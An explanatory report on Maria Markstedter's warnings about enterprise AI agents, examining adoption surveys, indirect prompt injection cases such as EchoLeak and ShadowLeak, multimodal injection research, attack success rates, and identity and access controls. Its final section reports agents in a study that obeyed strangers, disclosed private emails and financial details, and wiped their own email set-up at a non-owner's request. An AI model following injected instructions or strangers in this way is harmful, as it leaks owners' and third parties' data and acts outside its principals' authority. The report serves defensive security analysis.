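# Maria Markstedter's warnings about autonomous AI agents in enterprise systems

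## What did Markstedter predict about AI agents in business, and has it happened?

Maria Markstedter is a security researcher who specialises in Arm processors, which are used in nearly all mobile phones and many other connected devices. In 2017 she founded Azeria Labs, which trains security engineers to attack and defend Arm-based devices. Her research involves reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled code) and exploiting the flaws she finds. In 2022 she published a book on reverse engineering Arm software. She has also worked as chief product officer of Corellium, a startup that makes virtual Arm devices, and has sat on the review board for the Black Hat security conferences.

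On 9 August 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's release, Markstedter gave the opening keynote at Black Hat USA in Las Vegas. Black Hat (2023) had announced it as "Guardians of the AI Era: Navigating the Cybersecurity Landscape of Tomorrow". She argued that chatbots were only the first stage, and that businesses would later adopt AI agents and give them access to company data and applications.

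An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. These tools are functions the agent can call, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or send a message. A chatbot asked about an overdue invoice writes an answer, while an agent given the same task might look up the customer, check the payment records and email a reminder, choosing each step as it goes. Markstedter's talks also refer repeatedly to multimodal models, which take in more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound, and to nondeterministic systems, which can behave differently on different runs for the same request.

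There is little public record of her views on the subject. Class Central's course listing, *Guardians of the AI Era*, shows that Black Hat put the one-hour recording of her keynote on YouTube, but most of what circulates from it comes from the trade press. The fullest account is *Black Hat 2023 Keynote* by Crouse (2023), who worked from a transcript of a colleague's recording. SC Media's *Black Hat USA keynote*, Channel Futures' *Black Hat USA* and a conference round-up by Infosecurity Magazine (2023) add further quotations. The accounts agree on substance but sometimes differ in wording. For instance, Crouse quotes Markstedter as asking the industry to rethink "identity and asset management", while the other three have "identity access management", which fits the context better and is probably what she said. Her latest statement found dates from early 2024 and does not show what she thinks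 now.

### The steps of the prediction

Markstedter began by noting that companies had been banning employees from using ChatGPT because they feared that staff would leak sensitive data to an outside provider or that proprietary information would end up in the model's training data. She told the audience that someone who looked only at these bans might conclude that businesses were rejecting AI.

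Markstedter instead took the bans as a sign that "companies want control over their own data," as she said in SC Media's report, and that they also wanted to build the models' abilities into their own products and run them within their own infrastructure. Vendors had started to sell this as machine learning as a service, in which a company rents a model through a business cloud platform, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, instead of sending its staff to a public website. If she was right, the fear of leaks created a market for models much more closely connected to company data than the public chatbot was, rather than keeping AI out of companies.

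Markstedter also predicted that the models would become multimodal. She said the language models of 2023 were limited because they could analyse only one kind of input at a time, and that multimodal AI, after about two years as a concept, was starting to take off. Multimodality matters to businesses because much of their work arrives as scanned forms, screenshots and phone calls, which a text-only model cannot handle.

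According to Crouse, Markstedter said businesses really want a "super-smart workforce that can work all hours of the day" and draws no salary. She granted that the agents of the time were experimental and that people were "fumbling around" with them, but she thought real business uses were already emerging.

Her security warnings depend on the last step, which is that organisations would have to give agents access to what Infosecurity Magazine quotes her as calling "a multitude of data and first-party applications", meaning the company's own software. An agent cannot do the job of someone who uses the mailbox or the customer database unless it can open them too. She anticipated the reply that agents should and will stay subservient to humans, and answered that their usefulness "will be bound to the ability to be autonomous". An agent saves little labour if it must ask permission before every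 action, but without such checks it can do damage before anyone looks. She derived her three warnings from agents' access to company data and software: that agents would act on malicious content, that companies would have to rethink access management, and that their threat models would no longer hold.

She returned to the argument at Dynatrace Perform 2024, a software-monitoring company's conference. TechRadar's *The security implications of AI integration* (2024) reports a point she made there that is missing from accounts of the keynote. Multimodal models can process far more kinds of data than text-only ones, she said, but people use both for single exchanges in which they ask and the model answers. "This transactional nature just isn't the silver bullet that we were hoping for," she said. On this view, better models alone would not give businesses what they wanted, because a human would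 still have to start every exchange and act on every answer, a limit that agents would remove.

The bans had already happened by August 2023 and the hosted models were already on sale, so the real predictions are the last two steps, that businesses would adopt agents widely and that they would open their systems to them. Markstedter gave no figures for either. Channel Futures paraphrased her as saying that threat models would turn upside down "in the next few years", which is the closest thing to a date. She also said that the industry would either show that "autonomous, all-access agents" were far too risky or accept them and find ways to make them safe. Predictions this loose are hard to refute, so it is more useful to look at how far businesses have gone in adopting agents and opening their systems to them.

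### Why she expected security to lag

Markstedter expected companies to deploy agents before anyone knew how to secure them, partly because of competition. She said that whenever a new kind of technology appears, corporations race to dominate the market, and that such races "are not driven by a concern for safety and security", since security slows them down. She named Microsoft as the leader because it was rushing to add ChatGPT to all its products. She also compared the models of the day, which were controlled by companies racing for market share, to a troubled teenager who lies and makes things up but whom people trust anyway.

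Her other reason was the precedent of the first iPhone. She reminded the audience that it ran everything "as root", meaning every program had full control of the device. It had no sandboxing, which keeps one program away from another's data, and none of the usual defences that make a software flaw harder to exploit. Businesses built on it anyway. Jailbreakers, who broke Apple's restrictions on their own phones, then kept the company busy fixing security flaws, which "sparked a wave of security", as Crouse quotes her. Markstedter expected generative AI to follow the same pattern, with an insecure first version, fast adoption and fixes made under pressure.

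The iPhone comparison is good evidence that insecure products sell, but weaker evidence that the flaws will be fixed, because engineers in 2007 already knew how to build the defences that the iPhone lacked. Markstedter seems to have seen the difference. She said the security industry had found "good enough" solutions to most of the problems that earlier technologies caused, but now faced problems for which "we just don't have any solutions". She added that there was a lot of money in creating solutions. Much of her audience sold security for a living, which is a reason to check her forecast against the views of people with other interests.

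### How many businesses use agents

Crouse's article illustrates the prediction with ACT-1, a model that the startup Adept was building to operate web browsers and other software on a person's behalf. Adept's stated goal was a system that could do anything a human can do in front of a computer. It did not reach that goal on its own, and in June 2024, ten months after the keynote, it announced that its co-founders and part of its team were joining Amazon, which also licensed its technology. Other suppliers brought this kind of software to businesses.

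The most detailed adoption figures for 2026 come from the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries conducted in May and June. Its definition of an agent is similar to the one above, a system that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, meaning it had gone beyond trials, up from 27% the year before. A further 33% said theirs was piloting or experimenting with agents, and 27% said it was not using them. In smaller organisations, 22% were scaling agents, about the same as in 2025, while 37% were piloting or experimenting and 41% had none.

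The prediction has come true for a large and growing minority of big companies, but adoption has stalled among smaller ones. Even the 40% figure somewhat overstates how widely agents are used, because a company counts if it is scaling them in just one function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press reading of the same survey, notes that 12% of all respondents report scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Companies still use AI mainly through question-and-answer chatbots, which Markstedter found inadequate in 2024. In Tinkoff and colleagues' data, 47% of respondents are scaling chatbots across the organisation, against about 20% for agents.

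McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its respondents answer for their whole organisation, whatever their position in it. Official statisticians survey representative samples of firms and find much lower rates, though mostly for AI of any kind rather than agents specifically. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 57% of those firms used it in three functions or fewer. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, one of the few official sources to count agents separately, found that 16% of businesses used AI and that only 7% of those had adopted agentic AI, or roughly one UK business in a hundred. That figure may soon be out of date, because the share of UK businesses with ten or more employees that use AI almost tripled between autumn 2023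 and June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics.

Company size explains much of the gap between the survey that found 40% and the one that found 1%. Most firms are tiny, so a count of firms mainly counts small ones, whereas weighting by employment shows what share of workers are at firms that use AI. In a comparison of American surveys by the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau's figure is 18% of firms, while another survey, which weights by employment, has 78%. Weighting explains only part of that difference. When the Census researchers weighted their own data by employment, the figure rose from 18% to just 32%, so the rest must come from differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked. For assessing Markstedter's predictions, large companies matter more than the raw count of firms because they hold the most data, employ the most people and are adopting agents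 fastest.

Vendors report even higher figures. *Frontier Agent Platform*, a Microsoft presentation by Groeger, cites the company's 2025 Work Trend Index, in which 46% of respondents said their organisation was already using agents to "fully automate workstreams". McKinsey's survey of the same year found that only 27% of large organisations were scaling agents at all. Full automation is the stricter condition, so Microsoft's figure should be lower than McKinsey's. Because it is higher, and because Microsoft sells agents, it is better evidence of enthusiasm for agents than of their use.

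AI agents have hardly become a workforce without a salary either. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. The Census researchers found AI-related job cuts at just 2% of firms, and 66% of the firms using AI relied on it only to help workers with their tasks. These figures cover all AI, so they may hide a larger effect where agents are heavily used.

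These percentages don't measure how much an agent can access or do. An agent that searches a staff handbook counts the same as one that can issue refunds, though only the second is close to what Markstedter described.

### What has slowed adoption

Cost is part of it, because suppliers generally charge for models by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and an agent uses many of them on a long task. About one in five of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said so of agents in particular. Consumption has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. Still, 60% of the respondents expected their organisation to increase its spending on AI over the next year, so cost seems to be slowing adoption rather than preventing it.

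The consultants themselves put more weight on slow organisational change. Agents tend to disappoint when they are added to processes designed for people, and redesigning those processes takes time and willing managers. Nearly three-quarters of the survey's "high performers", the 6% of respondents who credit AI with a significant effect on profit, said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, found much the same at Adobe, Salesforce, the IT services company Kyndryl and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan. Their experience favoured fewer and more narrowly targeted agents, strict measurement of results, and business teams willing to rebuild their workflows from scratch.

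The remaining obstacle is trust, which bears most directly on Markstedter's claim that agents need autonomy to be useful. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said that they already let agents make certain changes to live systems with only automated checks and no human review, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. A 19-point drop in one month is suspiciously large, and may partly reflect differences between the two groups of respondents. The question also combines companies that allow such changes with companies that only plan to. But even the lower figure is a majority, and those companies have accepted the trade-off Markstedter described, at least for some tasks, while the rest still pay people to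 review agents' changes.

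## How can what an agent reads turn it against its owner?

Markstedter told her Black Hat audience to think of an agent as a person who trusts whatever is on the internet and, more dangerously, "does anything the internet tells it to do," as Crouse quotes her. A chatbot that relies on false information gives its user a wrong answer, which the user may notice, but an agent can act on what it reads, using its owner's access to files and accounts.

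The weakness comes from the way language models take in text. Before each step, the software around the model combines the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the agent's tools have brought back into one long input, and the model decides what to do next from all of it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the problem to this shared input, which has no reliable mechanism for keeping instructions apart from data. Programmers dealt with a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but current language models have no dependable equivalent. An attack also can't be identified from its wording alone, since "Please send me the March accounts" is a normal request from the finance director but an attack if it comes from a stranger.

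Six months before the keynote, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of attack as indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. An attacker places instructions in content that a model is likely to retrieve, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to the model. The researchers showed that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the chatbot beside the page. They also foresaw attacks that could make email assistants leak personal data or pass the malicious instructions on to other people's assistants. Markstedter brought this known research result to a business audience and added the prediction that companies would soon connect such systems to most of what they own.

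### An invoice agent and an outsider's email

Suppose a company has an agent that handles invoices. It can read the accounts inbox, open files on the finance drive and send email. An attack on it might go like this:

1. An employee asks the agent to go through the morning's email and list the invoices due for payment.
2. The agent calls its mailbox tool, and the text of every message joins the employee's request in the model's input.
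3. One message comes from an outsider. It contains a plausible invoice and, further down, a passage worded like a routine office procedure, which asks for certain finance records to go to an outside address.
4. The model may treat this passage as part of the job. If it does, the agent opens the records with its file tool and sends them with its mail tool.
5. The employee receives a correct list of invoices and sees nothing unusual.

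Nobody stole a password or installed malware, and the company had authorised the agent to do everything it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models uses a similar example and points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without targeting anyone in particular.

The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination behind this attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The invoice agent has all three. If it couldn't open the finance files, there would be little to steal, and if it read only colleagues' messages, the outsider would have no way in. If it couldn't send data out, the records would stay inside the company. But the trifecta describes only theft, and an agent that can delete files or change a supplier's bank details can do serious damage without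 sending any data out.

Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is then 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores one wording will often ignore similar ones. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts with a 17.8% success rate would have reached that level in eight. Persistence therefore helps the attacker less than the simple formula implies, but in this case it still more than quadrupled the chance of success.

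### Instructions in images and sound

Markstedter expected multimodal models to make the problem worse. According to SC Media, she warned that the more sources a system draws on, the greater the risk that someone has corrupted one of them. In her 2024 talk, she added that malicious instructions no longer had to be in the text of a website or email, since "they can be hidden in images and audio files," as TechRadar quotes her. The invoice agent, for example, could receive an email whose text is harmless but whose attached scanned invoice contains the instructions.

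Her evidence at the keynote was a paper that researchers at Cornell Tech had published the month before, *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023). The researchers altered pictures and sound recordings so that a chatbot asked to describe them would produce text the attacker had chosen. They started with an ordinary image and a target text, calculated which changes to the image would make the model more likely to produce that text, applied them, and repeated this hundreds of times. Formally, they looked for the change δ that minimises L(θ(x, image + δ), y*), where θ is the model, x is a question the user is likely to ask, y* is the target text, and L measures how far the model's output is from that target.

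The altered files kept most of their original content, and the chatbots could still answer questions about them. One sound clip made a chatbot called PandaGPT output a phishing message. A doctored image made another, LLaVA, talk like a pirate in the conversation that followed. The effect lasted because the image first made LLaVA write the attacker's instruction in its reply, and a chatbot processes the whole conversation again at every turn.

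The paper provides only limited evidence of what could happen to a business. Both chatbots were small open-source models without tools, so an attack could change only their replies. To calculate the changes, the attacker needed "white-box" access to the model's internal workings, which an outsider would not normally have for a commercial model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit on how visible the changes could be, and in the longer-lasting attacks the user could see the instruction in the chatbot's first reply. They call the examples "initial proofs of concept" and warn that others may not be able to reproduce them fully. Crouse's article describes the technique as one that "injects malicious instructions into code", but the paper does not report injecting anything into code. The paper supports Markstedter's claim that images and sounds can carry instructions, but it does not show that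 anyone could hijack a company's agent with them in 2023.

A simpler method, adding the instruction to the picture as text, may matter more now. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this first, and it failed on LLaVA and PandaGPT, but they thought it might work on models trained to read text in images, an ability an agent needs to process scanned invoices. In describing its choice of attack, *Walking the Embedding Space*, an October 2026 paper on stealing data through altered images, notes that the filters companies use against prompt injection generally check text but not an image's pixels.

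### Code that the agent fetches itself

Markstedter's other case was an agent that downloads malicious code while trying to solve a security problem. *Bracing for the AI-Driven Cybersecurity Landscape of Tomorrow* (Smith, 2023) gives a slightly different version, in which an agent asked to build an app downloads code containing a backdoor. Smith credits the point to "Sergienko", whom the article never introduces, so the name is probably a slip for Markstedter. In either version, the attacker doesn't have to tell the agent to do anything wrong, only leave malicious code where an agent looking for a solution will find it and run it.

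A test from August 2026 comes close to this. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic hired an outside firm to attack Claude Code, its programming agent, in a mode where an automatic safety check replaces most requests for human approval. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then set up a website where the agent, in trying to complete a harmless request, ended up running his code. His attack worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time.

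Rehberger's figure shows how little the 0% result covered. The firm had measured resistance to its own 72 scenarios, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions has little to detect in an attack that contains none. His sample was small and he designed the attack for this one product, so his figure doesn't estimate how often Claude Code fails in general use.

### Real products and real attackers

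The best-known match for Markstedter's email scenario is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from the findings of Aim Security, which discovered the flaw in January 2025. An outsider sent an employee an email that read like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions in the email. Copilot couldn't send email, so the attack made it put confidential data in a web address inside its answer. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically, as if to load a picture. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything.

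Copilot had all three parts of the trifecta, though its designers had not meant to give it an outward channel. Its filter for prompt injection missed the email because the instructions appeared to address a human reader. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

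EchoLeak matches her prediction closely but not completely. She spoke of malicious attachments, whereas EchoLeak used the text of the email, and Copilot was answering an employee's question rather than working on its own. She also said that "data infiltration", presumably meaning getting data out, would become "rather trivial", but the researchers had to get past several defences. EchoLeak was still easier for the attacker than an earlier Copilot flaw described in *Trust No AI* (2024), which also began with an email but needed the user to click a link. A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, which carries out long research tasks by itself and so is closer to the agents she had in mind. Hidden instructions in an email could make it search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to the attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might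 have had no record of the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no publicly known victims.

Security researchers found these flaws, so it is still unclear how often criminals use the technique. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Google's staff searched for typical phrases, had the company's Gemini model judge the intent behind each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages contained crude attempts to steal data or delete files, but Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

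Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no count for that category, so the growth may be from a very small base. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the study with one by the security company Forcepoint, which also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

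Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, roughly one in 124,000. Website operators had placed about four-fifths of these on their own sites. The researchers then gave pages with injections to 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, but compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its original structure. Both studies searched for known phrases, so they would have missed injections with unusual wording, and neither could cover private email, the route that worried Markstedter most. The attack she described is real, but these searches don't show criminals using it on a large scale.

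### How often attacks succeed

The agents of 2026 resist most of the malicious instructions they read, so "does anything the internet tells it to do" is no longer a fair description. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to get 13 leading models to follow such instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3%. Every model failed at least some of the time, and the attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

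Newer models resist these attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injection attacks that succeeded in the company's own tests fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Gray Swan has turned 1,804 of the attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. By Anthropic's account, a single attempt on this benchmark succeeds against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, the best figure after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, though Gray Swan ran the tests and Anthropic left its special defences against prompt injection off.

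The rates are very different when the attacker adapts. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker, trained it on 40 programming scenarios, and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's filters on, it succeeded in 12.80% of its attempts, and at least once in 36 scenarios. Few real attackers could practise on their exact target, and Anthropic calls the test "highly permissive".

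In that test's run without filters, a separate Anthropic safeguard made attacks more likely to succeed. To prevent misuse of Anthropic's models for hacking, it passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack went through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a break-in.

The results give only mixed support to Markstedter's worry about images, because the most vulnerable kind of work depends on who is attacking and how. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a graphical interface, where attacks had a 4.1% success rate after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding. But a version of the automated attacker trained for graphical interfaces succeeded in only 0.07% of its attempts, far less often than its coding counterpart.

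TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's results don't measure a given company's chance of suffering a breach, and the same is true of the other figures here. That chance also depends on how many attackers try, what the agent can do and whether anyone notices.

### Training and filters

Developers have lowered the success rates of these attacks mainly by training models to resist them and by putting filters around the models. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate injections, then trains its models to resist them while still completing the user's task. Anthropic uses one filter to check the results of tool calls for anything that looks like an injected instruction, and a second that can block dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. In Anthropic's tests of agents using a web browser across 110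 scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without these filters and never with both on.

Neither training nor filtering guarantees protection. Training teaches a model to resist attacks its developers could generate, and a filter catches attacks that resemble those its designers had in mind, but an attacker can look for something else. A filter that stops 99% of attacks still prevents a lot of harm at a company facing occasional, crude attempts. Willison calls such a filter "effectively worthless" in security because attackers will look for the remaining 1% and need to succeed only once. That is too strong for such a company, but closer to the truth for one facing a determined attacker. Even at the 0.21% success rate in OpenAI's tests, 500 independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, though this calculation is as simplified as the one above.

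The developers don't consider the problem solved. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection said in its *Beam Model Technical Report* that it was sponsoring a large public bounty for new injection attacks with other leading developers. The security vendor PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, reports successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in *FrontierBreach*, its test built on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Since some attacks will get through, companies also have to limit what an agent can reach and keep untrusted content away from the parts of the system that decide what the agent does.

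## Whose identity and permissions should an agent have?

If an agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, the damage depends on what its accounts let it do. Markstedter presented this as a problem for identity and access management, the systems an organisation uses to establish who or what is making a request and decide what it may do. In her fullest statement on the subject, in the 2024 talk, she said companies would have to re-evaluate access management because an agent is a nondeterministic system that can reach many business applications and "has the authorization to perform non-deterministic actions," as TechRadar quotes her.

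At the keynote, she also called for companies to re-evaluate "how we assess data security," according to Infosecurity Magazine. That has to include the company data that ends up in agents and models. An agent copies text from the systems it reads into its input, memory files and logs, and some companies also train models on internal records. A salary copied from the payroll database into an agent's memory is just as sensitive and needs the same protection, but the database's access rules don't automatically apply to the copy.

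In the reports of both talks, Markstedter named the problem without specifying a solution. The usual proposal is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. In a commentary on the keynote for SC Magazine (2023), Joseph Carson asked whether companies should apply it to agents, and suggested limiting each one to "the minimum dataset needed to make the best predictions". Carson worked for Delinea, which sells software for controlling privileged access, so he had a commercial interest in the idea. But the rule is decades older than AI agents, and most later proposals are versions of it.

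### Access for people and for programs

An employee logs in with a password and usually a second check, such as a code on a phone. The company's systems then grant permissions, generally by role, so an accounts clerk can open the finance drive but not the personnel files. The systems log each action under the clerk's name, and the company closes the account when the clerk leaves.

Programs that run without a person, such as a nightly backup, have service accounts. These use a stored key instead of a password and often keep the same permissions for years. Developers tend to give these accounts more permissions than they need. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Emerging Identity Imperatives of Agentic AI* notes that the extra permissions make software easier to build and troubleshoot but increase the damage if someone steals the credentials.

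With an ordinary program, extra permissions may do no harm for years. A backup program that is allowed to delete the originals won't do so unless that step is in its code, which an engineer can read. An agent's actions aren't fixed in advance, so it may use any permission it has. This is a good reason to single out nondeterminism, as Markstedter did. People are unpredictable too, but a clerk who starts emailing contracts to a stranger knows they could be fired, and can open only so many files in an afternoon.

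### Borrowed authority

The easiest way to connect an agent to a company's software is to let it use an employee's login. The agent can then do whatever the employee can, and the logs record its actions under the employee's name. After a leak, investigators may not be able to tell whether the employee or the agent opened a file. The agent also tends to keep this access between tasks, when it doesn't need it.

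An agent with borrowed authority is prone to what Norm Hardy called the "confused deputy" problem in a 1988 article of that name. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. It had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory, and it let users name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

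Hardy's remedy was to have users pass the compiler both a file's name and the right to write to it, so that the compiler would use the user's authority for the user's requests and its own authority only for its own tasks. This is harder to do with an agent. The outsider who emails the invoice agent has no right to open the finance drive, but the model reads the email and the employee's request as one input. When the model calls the file tool, the call comes from the agent, regardless of who prompted it.

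The problem grows when agents delegate work to each other. Suppose the invoice agent asks a purchasing agent to check an order. If the purchasing agent uses its own permissions, it may send back documents that the employee isn't allowed to see. If it uses the employee's permissions, a system the employee may not know about is acting with the employee's authority. The abstract of BSidesLuxembourg's May 2026 keynote, *Identity Security Just Exploded*, lists delegation among the parts of access management that "have never worked very well", even before agents.

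### Three ways to give the invoice agent access

Suppose the employee who uses the invoice agent can open 10,000 files, and this morning's invoices require 12 of them. The company could let the agent use the employee's access, or give it its own account, limited to a supplier folder with 600 files. It could also give the agent access to only the 12 files until the task ends.

| Access the agent uses | Files a hijacked agent could open | Name in the log | Cost in usefulness |
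|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's | 10,000 | The employee | None |
| Its own standing account | 600 | The agent | It can't follow a query outside the folder |
| Short-lived access for the task | 12 | The agent, with the task | Someone has to work out which 12 files it needs |

Giving the agent its own account cuts the exposure to 6% of the employee's files, and limiting its access to the task cuts it to 0.12%. But if an invoice cites a contract in the legal department's folder, only an agent with the employee's access can open the contract to check. An agent limited to 12 files has to stop when it needs a thirteenth. If it stops often, the employee will start approving requests without reading them, or the company will widen the access to avoid the interruptions. Software could grant the extra files automatically, but a hijacked agent can request them too. The software would need to check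 each request against a record that outsiders can't write to, such as the company's list of open orders.

A separate account also creates a new confused deputy if several people share the agent. A clerk who can open only 200 of the 600 files could ask the agent for something in the other 400. To prevent this, the system has to limit each answer to what both the agent and the clerk are allowed to see, and in a group chat to what everyone in the chat is allowed to see. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Authorization* attributes four severe vulnerabilities, in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce, to agents that served several users without any way to enforce this limit.

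The same article claims that every security problem with agents is one of identity and authorisation, which goes too far. A hijacked invoice agent can still email the 12 files to an outsider, or list a fraudulent invoice as due for payment, using only the access that its task requires. An expiry time doesn't help much here either, because the malicious email takes effect while the agent is working and its access is still valid. Expiry mainly protects against someone who steals the credentials and tries to use them later.

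Narrow access offers limited protection, especially when an agent trades. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. According to *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss Limits* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, the product has no built-in cap on losses and leaves customers to set limits on subaccounts. An agent needs permission to trade to do this job, and it can lose all the money in the subaccount without exceeding that permission. Companies therefore need to limit amounts and recipients as well as access, and to build those limits into the wider system.

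### Products and standards

Companies can now buy separate identities for their agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in May 2025, puts agents in Entra, the directory where many companies already keep their employees' accounts. Administrators can then set an agent's permissions, review its activity and shut it off without locking out an employee. A separate identity would fix the invoice agent's misleading log, but the company would still have to decide how many files the agent may open.

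Most services manage access on a person's behalf with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user might let an agent read a calendar but not change it. The program presents an access token, which works as a digital pass. A 2020 extension for exchanging these tokens allows a token to name the user, the program acting for them, and any earlier programs in a chain of delegation. The extension bars systems from basing access decisions on the earlier programs' names, which are included only as information. The purchasing agent's log could therefore show the invoice agent's part in a request, but this would not affect what the purchasing agent may open.

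Some vendors also want to check each action. Art Gilliland, the chief executive of Delinea, told theCUBE (2026) at Black Hat 2026 that companies should authorise each of an agent's actions when the agent attempts it, instead of granting static access. This goes further than Carson's proposal of three years earlier, which concerned the data an agent could see. Such a check could stop the invoice agent from sending finance records to an unknown address, even though the agent has permission to send email. But someone still has to write rules to distinguish normal messages from theft, and rules that are too strict will block real work.

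Standards bodies are at an earlier stage. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities. The paper's own experiment concerns whose orders an agent should obey, a problem that a separate identity doesn't solve.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

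Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI assistants. Four used the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could send email, chat on Discord, store files, run commands and rewrite their own operating instructions. Each ran on a separate virtual machine and had an owner who controlled its set-up. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

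People other than the owners asked the agents to list and transfer files, run commands and hand over emails, and the agents complied with most of these requests. One researcher got emails from an agent called Ash through conversation alone, without hidden text or any technical trick. He complained about a lost email, accused Ash of breaching privacy and said time was running out, then asked for a list of recent messages. Ash gave him 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, it supplied the text of nine emails, all unrelated to him.

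Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. To protect a secret, Ash also wiped its own email set-up at a non-owner's request, but the message containing the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

The agents refused some requests. Doug, one of the two running on Claude, would not arrange a meeting with its owner for a stranger, though it revealed the owner's private email address in the process. The agents also declined to transfer their configuration files. They were more likely to refuse requests that looked suspicious, which gives little protection against someone who can make a request look routine.

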